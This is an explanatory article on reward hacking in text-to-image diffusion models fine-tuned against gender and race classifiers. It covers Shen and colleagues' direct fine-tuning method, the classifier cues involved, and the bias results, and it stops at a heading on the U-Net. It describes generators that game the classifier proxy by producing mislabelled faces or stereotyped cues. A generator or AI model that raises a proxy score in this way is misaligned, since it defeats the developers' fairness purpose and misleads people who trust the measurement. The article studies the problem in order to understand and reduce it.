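# Reward hacking when image generators are fine-tuned against demographic classifiers for fairness

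## How a classifier becomes the judge of fairness in image generation

Text-to-image generators are machine-learning models that produce a picture from a written prompt. A prompt such as "a photo of a senator" doesn't specify gender, skin colour or age, so these come from the model's training, and over many pictures the results tend to over-represent some groups. Some remedies use a second model, a demographic classifier, which assigns a face image to a category of gender, race or age and gives a probability for each category. Developers then adjust the generator until the classifier's results match the proportions they want. Sometimes these results improve without the pictures becoming more varied in the way the developers intended, which researchers call reward hacking.

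A generated person has no identity beyond the picture, so every demographic category here, such as "female" or "Black", is a perceived one that a viewer or classifier assigns from appearance.

### From noise to picture

Most of the generators in this research are diffusion models. To train one, developers take real images and add random noise to them in small steps, typically 1,000, until only noise remains. A neural network learns to estimate how much of a noisy image is noise. Generation runs the other way: it starts from pure noise, and at each step the network estimates the noise and the sampling procedure removes part of it. In the notation of Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, one step is

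xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · (xₜ − (βₜ/√(1−ᾱₜ)) · ε(xₜ, t)) + σₜ·w

where xₜ is the noisy image at step t, ε is the network's noise estimate, and w is a little fresh random noise, scaled by σₜ. The coefficient βₜ gives the amount of noise that training added at that step, αₜ is 1 − βₜ, and ᾱₜ is the product of the α values up to step t. With a fast sampling method about 20 steps are enough. Stable Diffusion, the openly available family of models that many of these experiments use, does all this on a compressed version of the image, the latent, and a decoder turns the last latent into pixels.

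A network called the text encoder converts the prompt into vectors but does not process the image. At every step, the denoising network estimates the noise from these vectors and the current noisy latent. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks its input to a coarse grid and expands it again. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it is a transformer, in which every patch of the image can use information from every other patch and from the words of the prompt.

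Newer models often estimate a velocity instead of the noise. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for generators, describes this variant, called flow matching. The network gives the direction in which the noisy image should move at each moment, and the sampler follows it from noise to picture. Standard flow matching adds no randomness after the starting noise, so the same prompt and starting noise give the same picture. In both kinds of model, the early steps settle the overall structure and the late steps refine detail.

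Fine-tuning trains a finished model further for a narrower purpose by changing its weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. Changing all of them takes a lot of computing resources. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction called an adapter. The adapter adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W, and the shared inner dimension r of B and A is the rank. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, an adapter of rank 50 has 100,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. Shen and colleagues put adapters of rank 50 on the text encoder in their main experiments, while others attach adapters to the denoising network.

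Where the adapter is placed limits what training can change. An adapter on the text encoder changes the description that the denoising network works from, while an adapter on the denoising network changes how it turns any description into an image, including details such as skin texture. To see what fine-tuning changed, researchers can run the old and new models from the same starting noise and compare the images in pairs.

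### Why developers turn to a classifier

Image generators produce skewed demographics even when the prompt mentions no demographic attribute, and the size of the skew varies widely between models. *HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on such prompts and scored how evenly the images were spread across demographic categories, from 0 when all the images fell into one category to 1 when every category had an equal share. Scores for race ranged from 0.15 (Blip3-o) to 0.90 (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large). With the paper's five race categories, a score of 0.15 means that more than nine in ten images fell into one category. Chen and colleagues trained the classifier that labeled the images, and its errors affect the scores. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Korada, Lolla and Biswas, 2025) attributes the skew to training data collected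 from the web, whose biases the models reproduce.

This skew shows only in the proportions across many images, since a single image of a male senator is not unfair by itself. Shen and colleagues therefore treat fairness as matching distributions. Developers choose a target distribution, the proportions they want for a prompt, and train the generator to match it. The target need not be an even split. In one experiment, Shen and colleagues aimed for 75% young and 25% old people while balancing gender and race.

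Matching proportions means counting the images in each group, which requires a label for every image. In their gender experiment, Shen and colleagues trained for 10,000 iterations with batches of 24 images, or 240,000 images in total. At five seconds a face, one person would need more than 330 hours to label them. The labeling can't be done in advance because the generator changes after every update and produces a new batch, which must be labeled before the next update. A classifier can label a batch almost instantly. Auditors use classifiers for the same reason. In its acknowledgements, *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), a study of gender stereotyping across generations of image models, credits the developers of DeepFace, a face-analysis framework, with helping to make large-scale evaluation feasible on consumer hardware. Chen and colleagues describe human evaluation as subjective and costly.

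Some methods don't need a demographic classifier. A simple one inserts "male" or "female" at random whenever the prompt names a known occupation, but Shen and colleagues object that it fails for occupations nobody listed beforehand. Korada and colleagues' method uses no demographic labels. It finds clusters of similar images and steers generation towards an even spread over them. A demographic classifier adds control over named categories, so developers can ask for half women and half men and measure how close they are to that target.

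During training, the generator produces a batch of images for a prompt. A face detector may first cut out the faces. The classifier gives each face a probability for each demographic category, and a formula compares the batch with the target distribution to produce a fairness reward, a score that rises as the classifier-assigned categories approach the target. (Some methods use a loss, which falls instead; reversing its sign gives a reward.) An optimiser then changes the generator's weights to raise the reward, and the process repeats with a new batch.

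### A proxy and its purpose

The reward in this loop is a proxy for something the developers cannot measure directly. They want viewers to see a varied set of people, but the reward depends only on the classifier's output. Shen and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that classifiers trained on face images end up defining what visually represents a group, which may neglect everything outside the face and risks marginalising people with atypical features.

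A little arithmetic shows how proxy and purpose can come apart. Let q be the share of images in which a human viewer would see a woman. Let s be the share of those images that the classifier labels female, and f the share of the remaining images that it labels female by mistake. The share of "female" labels is then

m = s·q + f·(1 − q)

Suppose that viewers see women in 20% of the images, and that the classifier is right 95% of the time for both groups, so s is 0.95 and f is 0.05. It reports 23% female. Training now pushes m up to 50%. One way to get there is to raise q to 50%, which is what the developers want. But m also reaches 50% if q stays at 20% and f climbs to about 39%, that is, if the generator comes to produce men's faces that the classifier often mislabels. The reward is the same in both cases. Nor does the classifier's original accuracy rule out the second, because the developers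 measured it on images from before the training, and the training changes the images. (The numbers are an illustration and come from no experiment.)

Reward hacking means raising a measured reward in a way that does not serve the purpose it was chosen for. Ordinary optimisation can produce it without any intent, because training reinforces whatever weight changes raise the score. Most definitions in the literature on image models concern quality. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it as rising reward scores on images that humans judge to be worse. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines it more broadly, as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that worsens performance on the true objective.

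Experiments with the image model Janus-Pro show clearly how reward hacking works, though they did not involve demographics. The model was trained against several rewards, one at a time. With a reward that predicts human preference, the model's scores on that reward rose, but the images matched their prompts less closely and their colours became over-saturated. With an object detector as the reward, the detector's score rose, but the scenes became simpler and aesthetic quality scores fell. Under every reward, the images contained distorted objects, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head.

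Hong and colleagues also tested whether the rewards could detect such faults. They assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one visibly flawed one. The human-preference reward scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance, and the object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. If a reward does not fall when a fault appears, training on that reward cannot teach the generator to avoid the fault.

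The quality-based definition of reward hacking is too narrow for fairness rewards. A portrait can be sharp, attractive and faithful to its prompt, and the classifier can still count it towards the wrong group, or towards the right one because it relies on a stereotype. Hacking should be judged by whether the images serve the purpose of demographic balance, which is separate from image quality.

### Three forms of exploitation

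There are three ways a generator can meet a demographic target without achieving the target's purpose, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

With a **misled classifier**, the label changes but a human viewer's would not. For example, the classifier labels a face "female" that people would take for a man's. This is the rise in f from the arithmetic above. Shen and colleagues observed it when they fine-tuned the U-Net. The lead author went through generated images and marked those whose predicted gender did not match his own perception. This shows that the problem occurs but not how often, since the judgement is one person's and the published examples come without a rate.

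A **stereotyped cue** is a visible feature that is commonly associated with a group and affects the classifier's label, but isn't essential to membership. For example, the share of "female" labels rises because more of the generated people have long hair and makeup. Viewers may well agree with these labels, so q does rise, but the added women all resemble one another. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, found that Stable Diffusion, which had not been trained with a fairness reward, depicted nearly all Middle Eastern men as bearded, brown-skinned and in traditional attire. A stereotype in a fine-tuned model's pictures may therefore predate the fine-tuning, and only a comparison with the original model can show whether it does. It is disputed whether such a cue counts as a hack, since plenty of real women have long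 hair.

A **collateral change** is an unrequested shift in clothing, expression, background, age or another demographic attribute that accompanies the intended change. For example, when Shen and colleagues balanced gender and race together, the average share of old people in images of occupations fell from 20.2% to 14.7%, though the share varied widely between occupations. These figures also depend on a classifier, which the team trained separately to label age for the evaluation. The fairness reward had no term for age, so a drift towards younger faces did not lower the fairness score.

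Such side effects also occur when no classifier judges the images. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows pictures for the prompt "face of successful man with his house" in which earlier debiasing methods changed both the man's apparent race and the house behind him. One of those methods, Unified Concept Editing, edits the model's attention weights directly and does not train against a classifier's score. A changed background or a younger face may therefore come from how the generator links attributes. To blame the reward, one has to show that training against it made the change larger.

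## What gender and race classifiers respond to in a face

A fairness reward can only encourage image changes that affect the classifier's output. Which changes do so depends on the labeled photographs the classifier was trained on. Two widely used collections are CelebA, which has gender labels but no race labels, and FairFace, which has both.

### Where the labels come from

CelebA consists of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Annotators marked each photograph true or false for forty attributes, including "Smiling", "Heavy Makeup", "Wearing Lipstick" and "Male". The list has no "Female", so for a classifier trained on it, "female" means "not male". *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014), which introduced the collection, credits the labels to "a professional labeling company". *Fairness GAN* (2018) quotes a fuller account, which describes the annotators as 50 paid men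 and women aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China.

Labels in face-attribute datasets vary in quality. For *MAAD-Face* (2020), three people rechecked 50 positive and 50 negative examples of every attribute. They found the labels more than 90% accurate for 14 attributes and less than 70% accurate for two. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) reports that correcting CelebA labels produced a more accurate classifier.

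Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built *FairFace* to counter the predominance of White faces in such collections. It contains 108,501 faces, mostly from Flickr, in seven race groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Each face is also labeled with one of two genders and one of nine age groups (the age groups are listed in *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition*, 2024). Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged each face, and the researchers kept a label if at least two workers agreed on it. If all three differed, three new workers judged the face, and the researchers discarded the image if those workers did not agree either. The researchers then trained a model on the labels, ran it on the same images and rechecked by hand every image where the model's prediction differed from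 the label.

The labels in both collections are therefore other people's impressions. FairFace requires two of three workers to agree on a label. At least two always agree on gender, because there are only two options, so an androgynous face gets as firm a label as any other. All three can disagree on race, which has seven options, and FairFace then removes the faces that people find hardest to classify.

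### Why any predictive feature will do

A classifier of this kind is a neural network that computes a score zₖ for each category k and converts the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The training loss for one photograph is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the annotators' label. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. The loss depends only on p, so the network can learn to use any visible feature that helps predict the label, whether or not that feature has much to do with gender or race.

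An example with invented numbers shows how hair length can change a classifier's label. Suppose that half the faces in a collection are labeled "female", and that 80% of the women and 10% of the men have long hair. Then 80/(80 + 10), or 89%, of the long-haired faces are women's. A classifier that uses only hair length would minimize its loss by giving every long-haired face a 0.89 probability of "female". If hair length is independent of the other cues within each gender, long hair multiplies the odds of "female" by eight. Suppose a short-haired face has other features that put the odds of "female" at one to four, or 20%, and short hair is treated as no evidence either way. Giving that face long hair, with no other change, raises the odds to two to one, or 67%, and the label changes.

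Many features carry information about gender. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) removed different parts of pictures and trained a new gender classifier on what was left each time. They used whole scenes from the COCO and OpenImages datasets instead of cropped faces. They measured each classifier by its AUC, which is the chance that it gives a random picture labeled female a higher "female" score than a random picture labeled male. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

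| What the classifier received (COCO) | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| The person on a black background | 92.7% |
| The background, with the person's shape masked out | 79.6% |
| A list of the objects in the scene | 75.4% |
| The person's white silhouette on black | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
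| The average red, green and blue of the picture | 58.0% |

The objects most strongly associated with "female" included hair driers, handbags and teddy bears, and those most strongly associated with "male" included skateboards, ties and snowboards. Meister and colleagues suggest that an image's average colour predicts gender because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear close up and have lighter skin.

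These numbers measure the information available in the pictures, and any one classifier may use only some of it. When the person was visible, blacking out the background lowered performance by less than one percentage point, so the background added little information beyond the person's appearance. Cropping to the face removes most of the scene but leaves the hairline, makeup, facial hair, expression and skin. To find out which of these a face classifier uses, researchers have to change one and keep the rest the same.

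### Skin tone, hair and makeup in gender labels

After an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial gender classifiers made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on anyone else, two studies tried to find out what in a face the classifiers respond to. For *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues assembled a close copy of the audit's test set, 1,204 photographs of parliament members from African and European countries. IBM's Watson classifier correctly classified 82.5% of the dark-skinned women and at least 98.5% of every other group.

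Skin tone itself seems to cause few of Watson's errors in classifying women's gender. Muthukumar and colleagues changed the brightness of the skin in each photograph and kept the face, hair and clothing as they were. When they lightened the skin of 212 dark-skinned women, Watson's score, which runs from 0 for female to 1 for male, moved by no more than 0.1 for 86.6% of them. Lightening corrected the label for only five of the women, or nine with a second, more realistic method. Darkening the skin of 296 light-skinned women produced no new errors with the first method and two with the second.

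Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion with synthetic faces in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*. They used StyleGAN2, an image generator that turns a list of numbers into a face, and found ways to adjust the numbers that mainly change skin tone, hair length or perceived gender. They then made 1,000 sets of eight matched faces, with one face for each combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Because changing one feature can alter others, five annotators rated every attribute of every image. The team then removed unrealistic and ambiguous faces, as well as children and teenagers, which left 5,335 images.

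They trained one gender classifier on CelebA and another on FairFace, and counted an error whenever the label differed from the annotators' judgement. To separate the attributes, they fitted a logistic regression,

log(e / (1 − e)) = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼxⱼ

where e is the probability of an error, xⱼ is 1 if the face has attribute j and 0 otherwise, and βⱼ is the attribute's effect with the others held constant. Skin tone had a negligible effect in both classifiers. Facial hair, perceived gender, makeup, hair length and age all had significant ones.

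One flaw weakens the finding on skin tone. When the generator turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman, it tended to add earrings, which nobody had annotated. The earrings may have led the classifiers to label some of those women correctly, and that would hide an effect of dark skin. The photographs of parliament members don't have this problem and gave the same result.

The evidence that hair length affects gender classifiers is stronger for women than for men. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that classifiers mislabelled women as "male" more often when their hair was shorter. Hair length made almost no difference on men's faces, but the generator often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, and a beard makes the label "male" more likely. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how the classifiers would label a clean-shaven man with long hair.

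The parliament photographs fit this pattern. Watson recognised 92% of the long-haired dark-skinned women and 75% of the short-haired ones, and 29 of the 33 dark-skinned women it mislabeled had short hair. Muthukumar and colleagues nevertheless concluded that hair was unimportant, because the gap between darker and lighter women remained (66.3% against 80.6% in one version) when they cropped out the hair and trained new classifiers on the cropped faces. Hair therefore can't explain the whole gap, but a classifier trained without hair has to use something else, so the test doesn't show how much Watson relied on hair when it was visible. Lengthening the hair on a synthetic face is a more direct test. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) also names hairstyle as one of the main issues in gender classification.

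The evidence that classifiers respond to makeup is indirect. Muthukumar and colleagues searched each photograph for the smallest set of features that was enough on its own to keep a CelebA-trained network's label the same. For women, this set was mostly the lips, eyes and cheeks, with the lips pink or red, and for men it was the nose and forehead. They suspect that the network learned this from celebrities, who wear more makeup than most people. However, they did not add or remove makeup, and the shape of the lips may matter as well as their colour. The regression on synthetic faces did link makeup to errors, but it relied on makeup that annotators noticed, which the researchers had not set out to vary.

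These classifiers all date from 2018 to 2020, and newer ones may not have the same sensitivities. Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded from their results that training sets should include more photographs of long-haired men and short-haired women of all races, which would make hair length a poorer predictor of the gender label.

### Happy and unhappy women

In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, a newer study, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested gender classifiers on the output of diffusion models, which is closer to what a fairness reward has to score. They were studying "algorithmic lookism", their term for AI systems favoring people because of their looks. They generated 26,400 pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium. Each prompt asked for a front photo of an Asian, Black or White man or woman, usually with an adjective such as "happy", "unhappy", "intelligent" or "unattractive".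 They cropped the pictures to the face and ran three gender classifiers on them, InsightFace, DeepFace and one trained on FairFace.

In the Stable Diffusion 2.1 pictures, InsightFace labeled 84.8% of the "happy" women and 28.5% of the "unhappy" ones as female. DeepFace's figures were 68.7% and 11.3%. For "intelligent" and "unintelligent" women, InsightFace's figures were 76.2% and 32.8%. FairFace's accuracy on women varied much less, from 91.3% for "unhappy" to 100% for "attractive".

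The gap remained with the newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5. On its pictures of "unhappy" women, InsightFace was right 12.3% of the time and DeepFace 9.7%. For "unhappy" Black women, InsightFace was right 1% of the time.

DeepFace's results suggest that "happy" and "unhappy" shift its accuracy on images of women in opposite directions, because its accuracy for prompts without an adjective was 51.1%, between the figures for the two adjectives. This is harder to tell for InsightFace, because the paper gives its accuracy on women for prompts without an adjective as 80.9%, but the breakdown by race (90.0%, 39.5% and 57.0%, from groups of equal size) averages 62.2%.

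The study's design limits what we can conclude from these numbers. Doh and colleagues counted a label as correct if it matched the gender word in the prompt, but did not check whether viewers would see the face as a woman's, so some of the "errors" may be images in which the generator failed to depict a woman. The adjectives also changed more than the expression. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, "unhappy" mainly produced exaggerated frowns and downturned mouths, but in version 3.5 the unhappy women also looked older and less groomed and wore no makeup, and any of these differences could have changed the label.

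This study did not train a generator, so the effect on training is an inference. In the formula from the previous section, the mood of the picture changes s, the share of women whom the classifier labels female. If half of a generator's pictures show women and InsightFace never mislabels a man, the measured share of women is 14% when all the women look like the "unhappy" ones and 42% when they all look like the "happy" ones. The actual share is 50% in both cases. A generator rewarded for the label "female" is therefore also rewarded for a smile, or for whatever else distinguishes the two sets of faces.

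Some evidence suggests that the smile itself does not make classifiers more likely to answer "female". Balakrishnan and colleagues included facial expression in their regression but do not list it among the attributes with a significant effect. Men were also more likely to smile than women in the photograph collections they compared, which would not teach a classifier to associate smiling with women. However, their regression combined errors on both genders. If a smile made "female" more likely on every face, it would reduce errors on women and increase them on men, and the two effects could partly cancel. Similarly, Doh and colleagues report that, for some classifiers, accuracy on men fell when the adjective was positive. Changing only the expression on otherwise identical faces would settle whether the smile itself has an effect.

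How much the generator can gain from the cue, whatever it is, depends on the classifier. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the gap between "unhappy" and "happy" women that the generator could exploit is 56 percentage points with InsightFace but less than nine with the FairFace classifier.

### Skin tone and race labels

Skin tone hardly affects gender labels, but this is little evidence about its effect on race labels. Both brightness experiments recorded only perceived gender, so neither measured how much darkening the skin makes a face more likely to be labelled "Black" or "Indian".

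Skin tone and race are different quantities. Kärkkäinen and Joo measured skin colour from light to dark across their seven race groups and found that it could not separate many of them, such as East Asian and White. Skin colour also varies widely within each group, and lighting can make the same person look lighter or darker in different photographs. A classifier trained on these labels therefore needs other features to tell an East Asian face from a White one. But where two groups differ in average skin tone, brightness predicts the label, so the classifier will use it. A generator could then change some race labels by darkening the skin without changing the facial features. This follows from how classifiers learn, but an experiment would have to show how large the effect is.

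The labels differ between collections. The original parliament benchmark records skin tone but not race. *Fairness GAN* divides CelebA's celebrities into two skin-tone classes, based on its researchers' ratings of one photograph of each person. FairFace has seven races, and Kärkkäinen and Joo had to merge some of them to test their classifier on older collections, which had fewer. They treat Latino as a race that people can judge from a face, though they note that others often treat it as an ethnicity and that Asian immigrants in Latin America can be Latino. FairFace has to label such a person as either Asian or Latino.

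The choice of categories changes the target of a fairness reward. If the target is an even split, 14% of the faces should be White under FairFace's seven races, but 33% should be under the three races in the lookism study's prompts.

Broad categories can also hide a lack of variety. Doh and colleagues saw only people who looked Chinese, Korean or Japanese among the faces that both versions of Stable Diffusion produced for "Asian". A classifier with a single "Asian" category could count these pictures as fully meeting a target for Asian people, but one with FairFace's categories could show that Southeast Asian and Indian faces were missing.

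### People outside the categories

Some researchers reject the classification of gender from appearance altogether. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models*, argue that nobody should determine or predict a person's gender from looks alone, and point out that existing classifiers perform poorly on transgender people. Their alternative is to count things that are plainly visible. They prompt a generator with "a man" or "a woman" in 16 situations, such as riding a bike, and record how often each of 15 items of clothing and accessories appears, including dresses, suits and ties. The score is the average absolute difference between the two frequencies:

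GEP = (1/n) Σⱼ |f(woman, j) − f(man, j)|

where f(woman, j) is the share of pictures of women that contain item j, and n is the number of items. This measures stereotyped clothing directly and needs no gender classifier. But the gender is already in the prompt, so the score can't tell developers what share of "senators" are women, and that is the number a demographic target needs.

Meister and colleagues call the output of gender classifiers nearly incoherent. They argue that a model that can predict the label from an outline or a few coloured squares may be predicting who is most likely to hold an umbrella. This objection is strongest for the pictures in which they had hidden the person. With the person in view, their classifier did far better and could confidently label a woman playing tennis or a man in a static close-up. But the cue experiments on hair show that cropping the image to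 the face doesn't remove the problem.

Measurements of gender tend to exclude androgynous people. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, labeled gender with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, and kept only pictures for which it gave one gender a probability of at least 0.9. They wanted to exclude blurred and obscured faces, but this rule also excludes clear pictures of people whose gender is ambiguous. Balakrishnan and colleagues had annotators rate gender on a five-step scale and then removed the faces in the middle. Adding a third category would not necessarily help, because inferring from appearance that someone is non-binary risks misrepresenting them, as Seshadri and colleagues warn.

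A reward based on a classifier can't measure how often a generator depicts groups the classifier has no category for. If the classifier has two genders and the target is half women and half men, a generator can reach a perfect score without ever depicting an androgynous person. Kärkkäinen and Joo based FairFace's races on the US census categories, but dropped Native Americans, Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders because they found very few photographs of them. A generator trained against FairFace's seven races can therefore meet its target for racial balance without ever producing a Native American face.

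## Fine-tuning through the classifier's gradients

Shen and colleagues, who saw U-Net fine-tuning mislead a gender classifier, developed the training method behind it, called direct fine-tuning. The method computes a loss on the finished image and passes its gradient back through the sampling steps to the generator's weights. The gradient gives how much a small change in each trainable weight would raise or lower the loss. Each update therefore depends on how the classifier's output responds to every pixel of the face, not only on the label.

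They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts of the form "a photo of the face of a {occupation}, a person", with 1,000 occupations for training and another 50 for testing. They trained the gender classifier on CelebA. For race they used FairFace, but their classifiers struggled to separate some of its categories, so they merged the categories into four classes: White, Middle Eastern and Latino people; East and Southeast Asian people; Black people; and Indian people.

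### Which faces should change

To reach a target of half women, the method has to decide which images in a batch should show women. Shen and colleagues do this with a distributional alignment loss, which works in four steps:

1. The classifier gives each of the N images a vector p⁽ⁱ⁾ of class probabilities.
2. The method draws N classes at random from the target distribution. For half women and half men, this amounts to N coin flips.
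3. It matches the drawn classes to the images at the lowest total cost, σ* = argmin Σᵢ |p⁽ⁱ⁾ − u^(σᵢ)|₂, where u is a vector with a 1 for the drawn class and 0 elsewhere. Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem.
4. It averages the matching over all possible draws, or over a sample of them. Each image then has a probability of receiving each class. The most probable class becomes its target y⁽ⁱ⁾, and that probability is the confidence c⁽ⁱ⁾.

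The loss is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and these targets:

L_align = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[c⁽ⁱ⁾ ≥ C] · (−log p⁽ⁱ⁾(y⁽ⁱ⁾))

The bracket equals 1 if the confidence reaches a threshold C and 0 otherwise, so images with uncertain targets add nothing.

The gender experiment used 24 images per batch and a threshold of 0.8. With two classes, the optimal matching ranks the faces by their probability of "female" and gives the "female" targets to the highest-ranked ones. The tenth face gets "female" if at least ten of the 24 coin flips come up female, which has a probability of 84.6%. For the eleventh face, the probability is 72.9%, below the threshold. The ten highest-ranked faces therefore get the target "female", the ten lowest get "male" by symmetry, and the loss ignores the four in between. If the classifier initially labels three of the 24 faces female, those three already match their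 target, and seven faces that it labels male have to change.

Shen and colleagues also considered a fixed split of twelve and twelve. They rejected it as too strict for a small batch and too sensitive to the ranking, since the twelfth and thirteenth faces would get opposite targets even if their probabilities were almost equal.

The matching picks the faces that need the smallest change, as measured by the classifier's probabilities, so a face that is close to "female" for the classifier may not be close for a human viewer.

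Cross-entropy also keeps falling after the label has changed. A face counts as female once its probability passes 0.5, but its loss continues to fall, from 0.67 at a probability of 0.51 to 0.01 at 0.99. The gradient with respect to the classifier's score is proportional to 1 − p, so it shrinks from 0.49 to 0.01 over this range but never reaches zero. If longer hair or redder lips raise the probability further, adding them to a face already classified as female lowers the alignment loss. This may lead to exaggerated faces, but that is an inference from the formula, and Shen and colleagues did not measure exaggeration. A reward that only counts labels doesn't create this pressure, but it also doesn't move faces away from the boundary, where another classifier might label them differently.

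### Keeping the rest of the picture

Training on the alignment loss alone could change anything in the picture as long as the classifier's probabilities improved. Shen and colleagues therefore keep a frozen copy of the original generator, run it from the same starting noise, and penalize differences between the new image x and the original image o:

L_img = (1 − cos(CLIP(x), CLIP(o))) + (1 − cos(DINO(x), DINO(o)))

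CLIP and DINO are networks that turn an image into a vector. The cosine similarity of two vectors, written cos, is 1 when they point the same way. Shen and colleagues use both networks because CLIP learned from images paired with text and DINO from images alone, and they warn that each may have its own biases.

The weight of this penalty depends on the image. In the gender experiment, it was 8 if the original face already had its target gender. If the face had to change, the weight was 1.6 outside the face and 0.32 on it, so the method penalized changes to a face 25 times more heavily when its gender already matched the target. For race, the three weights were 6, 3.6 and 1.08, which left less freedom to alter a face that had to change.

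A further loss protects the realism of faces, because the alignment loss can edit them heavily. A face-recognition network compares each generated face with a collection of real photographs, and the loss is one minus the similarity to the closest match. In the gender experiment, the photographs came from CelebA, and so did the classifier's training data. This loss penalizes faces that resemble no real face, but it offers little protection against stereotyped styling. A face with heavy makeup has plenty of close matches among celebrities. (This too follows from the design and not from a test.)

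The alignment and realism losses apply only to the face region, and only to the largest face if an image has several. If the detector finds no face, only the penalty for differing from the original applies.

### Sending the gradient through the sampling steps

The generator's weights affect the finished image through every sampling step, which makes the gradient hard to use. If z₀ is the final latent and ε⁽ᵗ⁾ is the network's noise estimate at step t, the exact gradient with respect to the weights θ is

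dz₀/dθ = −Σₜ Aₜ · Bₜ · ∂ε⁽ᵗ⁾/∂θ

Here Aₜ is a number that depends only on the noise schedule. Bₜ accounts for indirect effects: a change in one noise estimate changes the latent that the network receives at every later step. It is a product with one factor for each of those later steps,

Bₜ = Πₛ₌₁ᵗ⁻¹ (I − (βₛ/√(1−ᾱₛ)) · ∂ε⁽ˢ⁾/∂zₛ)

and the product is longest for the steps closest to pure noise, where sampling begins. Suppose that each factor enlarged the gradient by half. With 20 steps, the first step would then have about 2,200 times the influence of the last. (The factor is invented, but Shen and colleagues did find that the size and variance of the gradient explode towards the noisy end.)

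To test the exact gradient, they tried to make the model reproduce one fixed image by adjusting a few trainable vectors in the prompt. The loss had not fallen after 1,000 iterations. They then replaced Aₜ with 1 and Bₜ with the identity matrix, which leaves

(dz₀/dθ)adjusted = −Σₜ ∂ε⁽ᵗ⁾/∂θ

With this adjusted gradient the loss fell. Replacing Bₜ alone was enough to make training work, and replacing Aₜ made it more stable.

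The adjusted gradient is an approximation that treats the latent at each step as fixed. It keeps each step's direct effect on the final image but omits how later steps build on earlier ones. Early steps settle the overall structure of a picture, so the approximation may favor changes to surface detail over changes to the shape of a face. No experiment has compared the adjusted and exact gradients, and a comparison would be hard because training does not work at all with the exact gradient.

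Even with the approximation, each gender or race experiment still took about 48 hours on eight A100 GPUs. The number of sampling steps varied randomly between 19 and 23 to keep the model from adapting to one schedule.

### How much the measured balance improved

To evaluate the results, Shen and colleagues trained separate gender and race classifiers that had supplied no gradient during training. For each test occupation they generated 60 images to measure gender, 80 for race and 160 for the combination, and calculated

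bias = average of |freq(i) − freq(j)| over all pairs of groups

where freq(i) is the share of images in group i. For gender this is just the difference between the share of men and the share of women. A bias of 0.67 means about 83% of one gender and 17% of the other.

| Attribute balanced in training | Gender bias | Race bias | Gender-and-race bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
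| Gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Gender and race | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The columns have different scales. If all the images fell into one group, the bias would be 1 for gender, 0.5 for race and 0.25 for the eight combined groups, so the original model's 0.21 in the last column is close to the worst possible value. A perfectly balanced generator would still score about 0.10 for gender, 0.06 for race and 0.03 for the combination, because a finite sample is rarely split evenly. Joint training came fairly close to these values.

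The other methods Shen and colleagues tested for gender did much worse. Their biases ranged from 0.47 for Concept Algebra, which edits the model's noise estimates, to 0.98 for debiasVL, which edits the text vectors and increased the skew.

Balancing one attribute did little to reduce bias in the other. After training on race alone, gender bias rose from 0.67 to 0.74, though bias varies so much across occupations that the increase could be due to chance. Joint training reduced gender bias more than training on gender alone did. It isn't clear why, because the joint experiment also used larger batches, more iterations and a different classifier, trained on FairFace.

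The improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of prompt. On 40 image captions about occupations, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting.", joint training reduced gender bias from 0.60 to 0.32 and race bias from 0.39 to 0.30. When prompted for a painting of a woman, the fine-tuned model still produced women, and more of them were Asian, but the numbers of Black and Indian women did not rise similarly. The lead author also noticed some unnatural skin, noisier cartoons and a poorer likeness of the rapper Snoop Dogg, but based this on a small set of images.

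### The U-Net and the misled classifier

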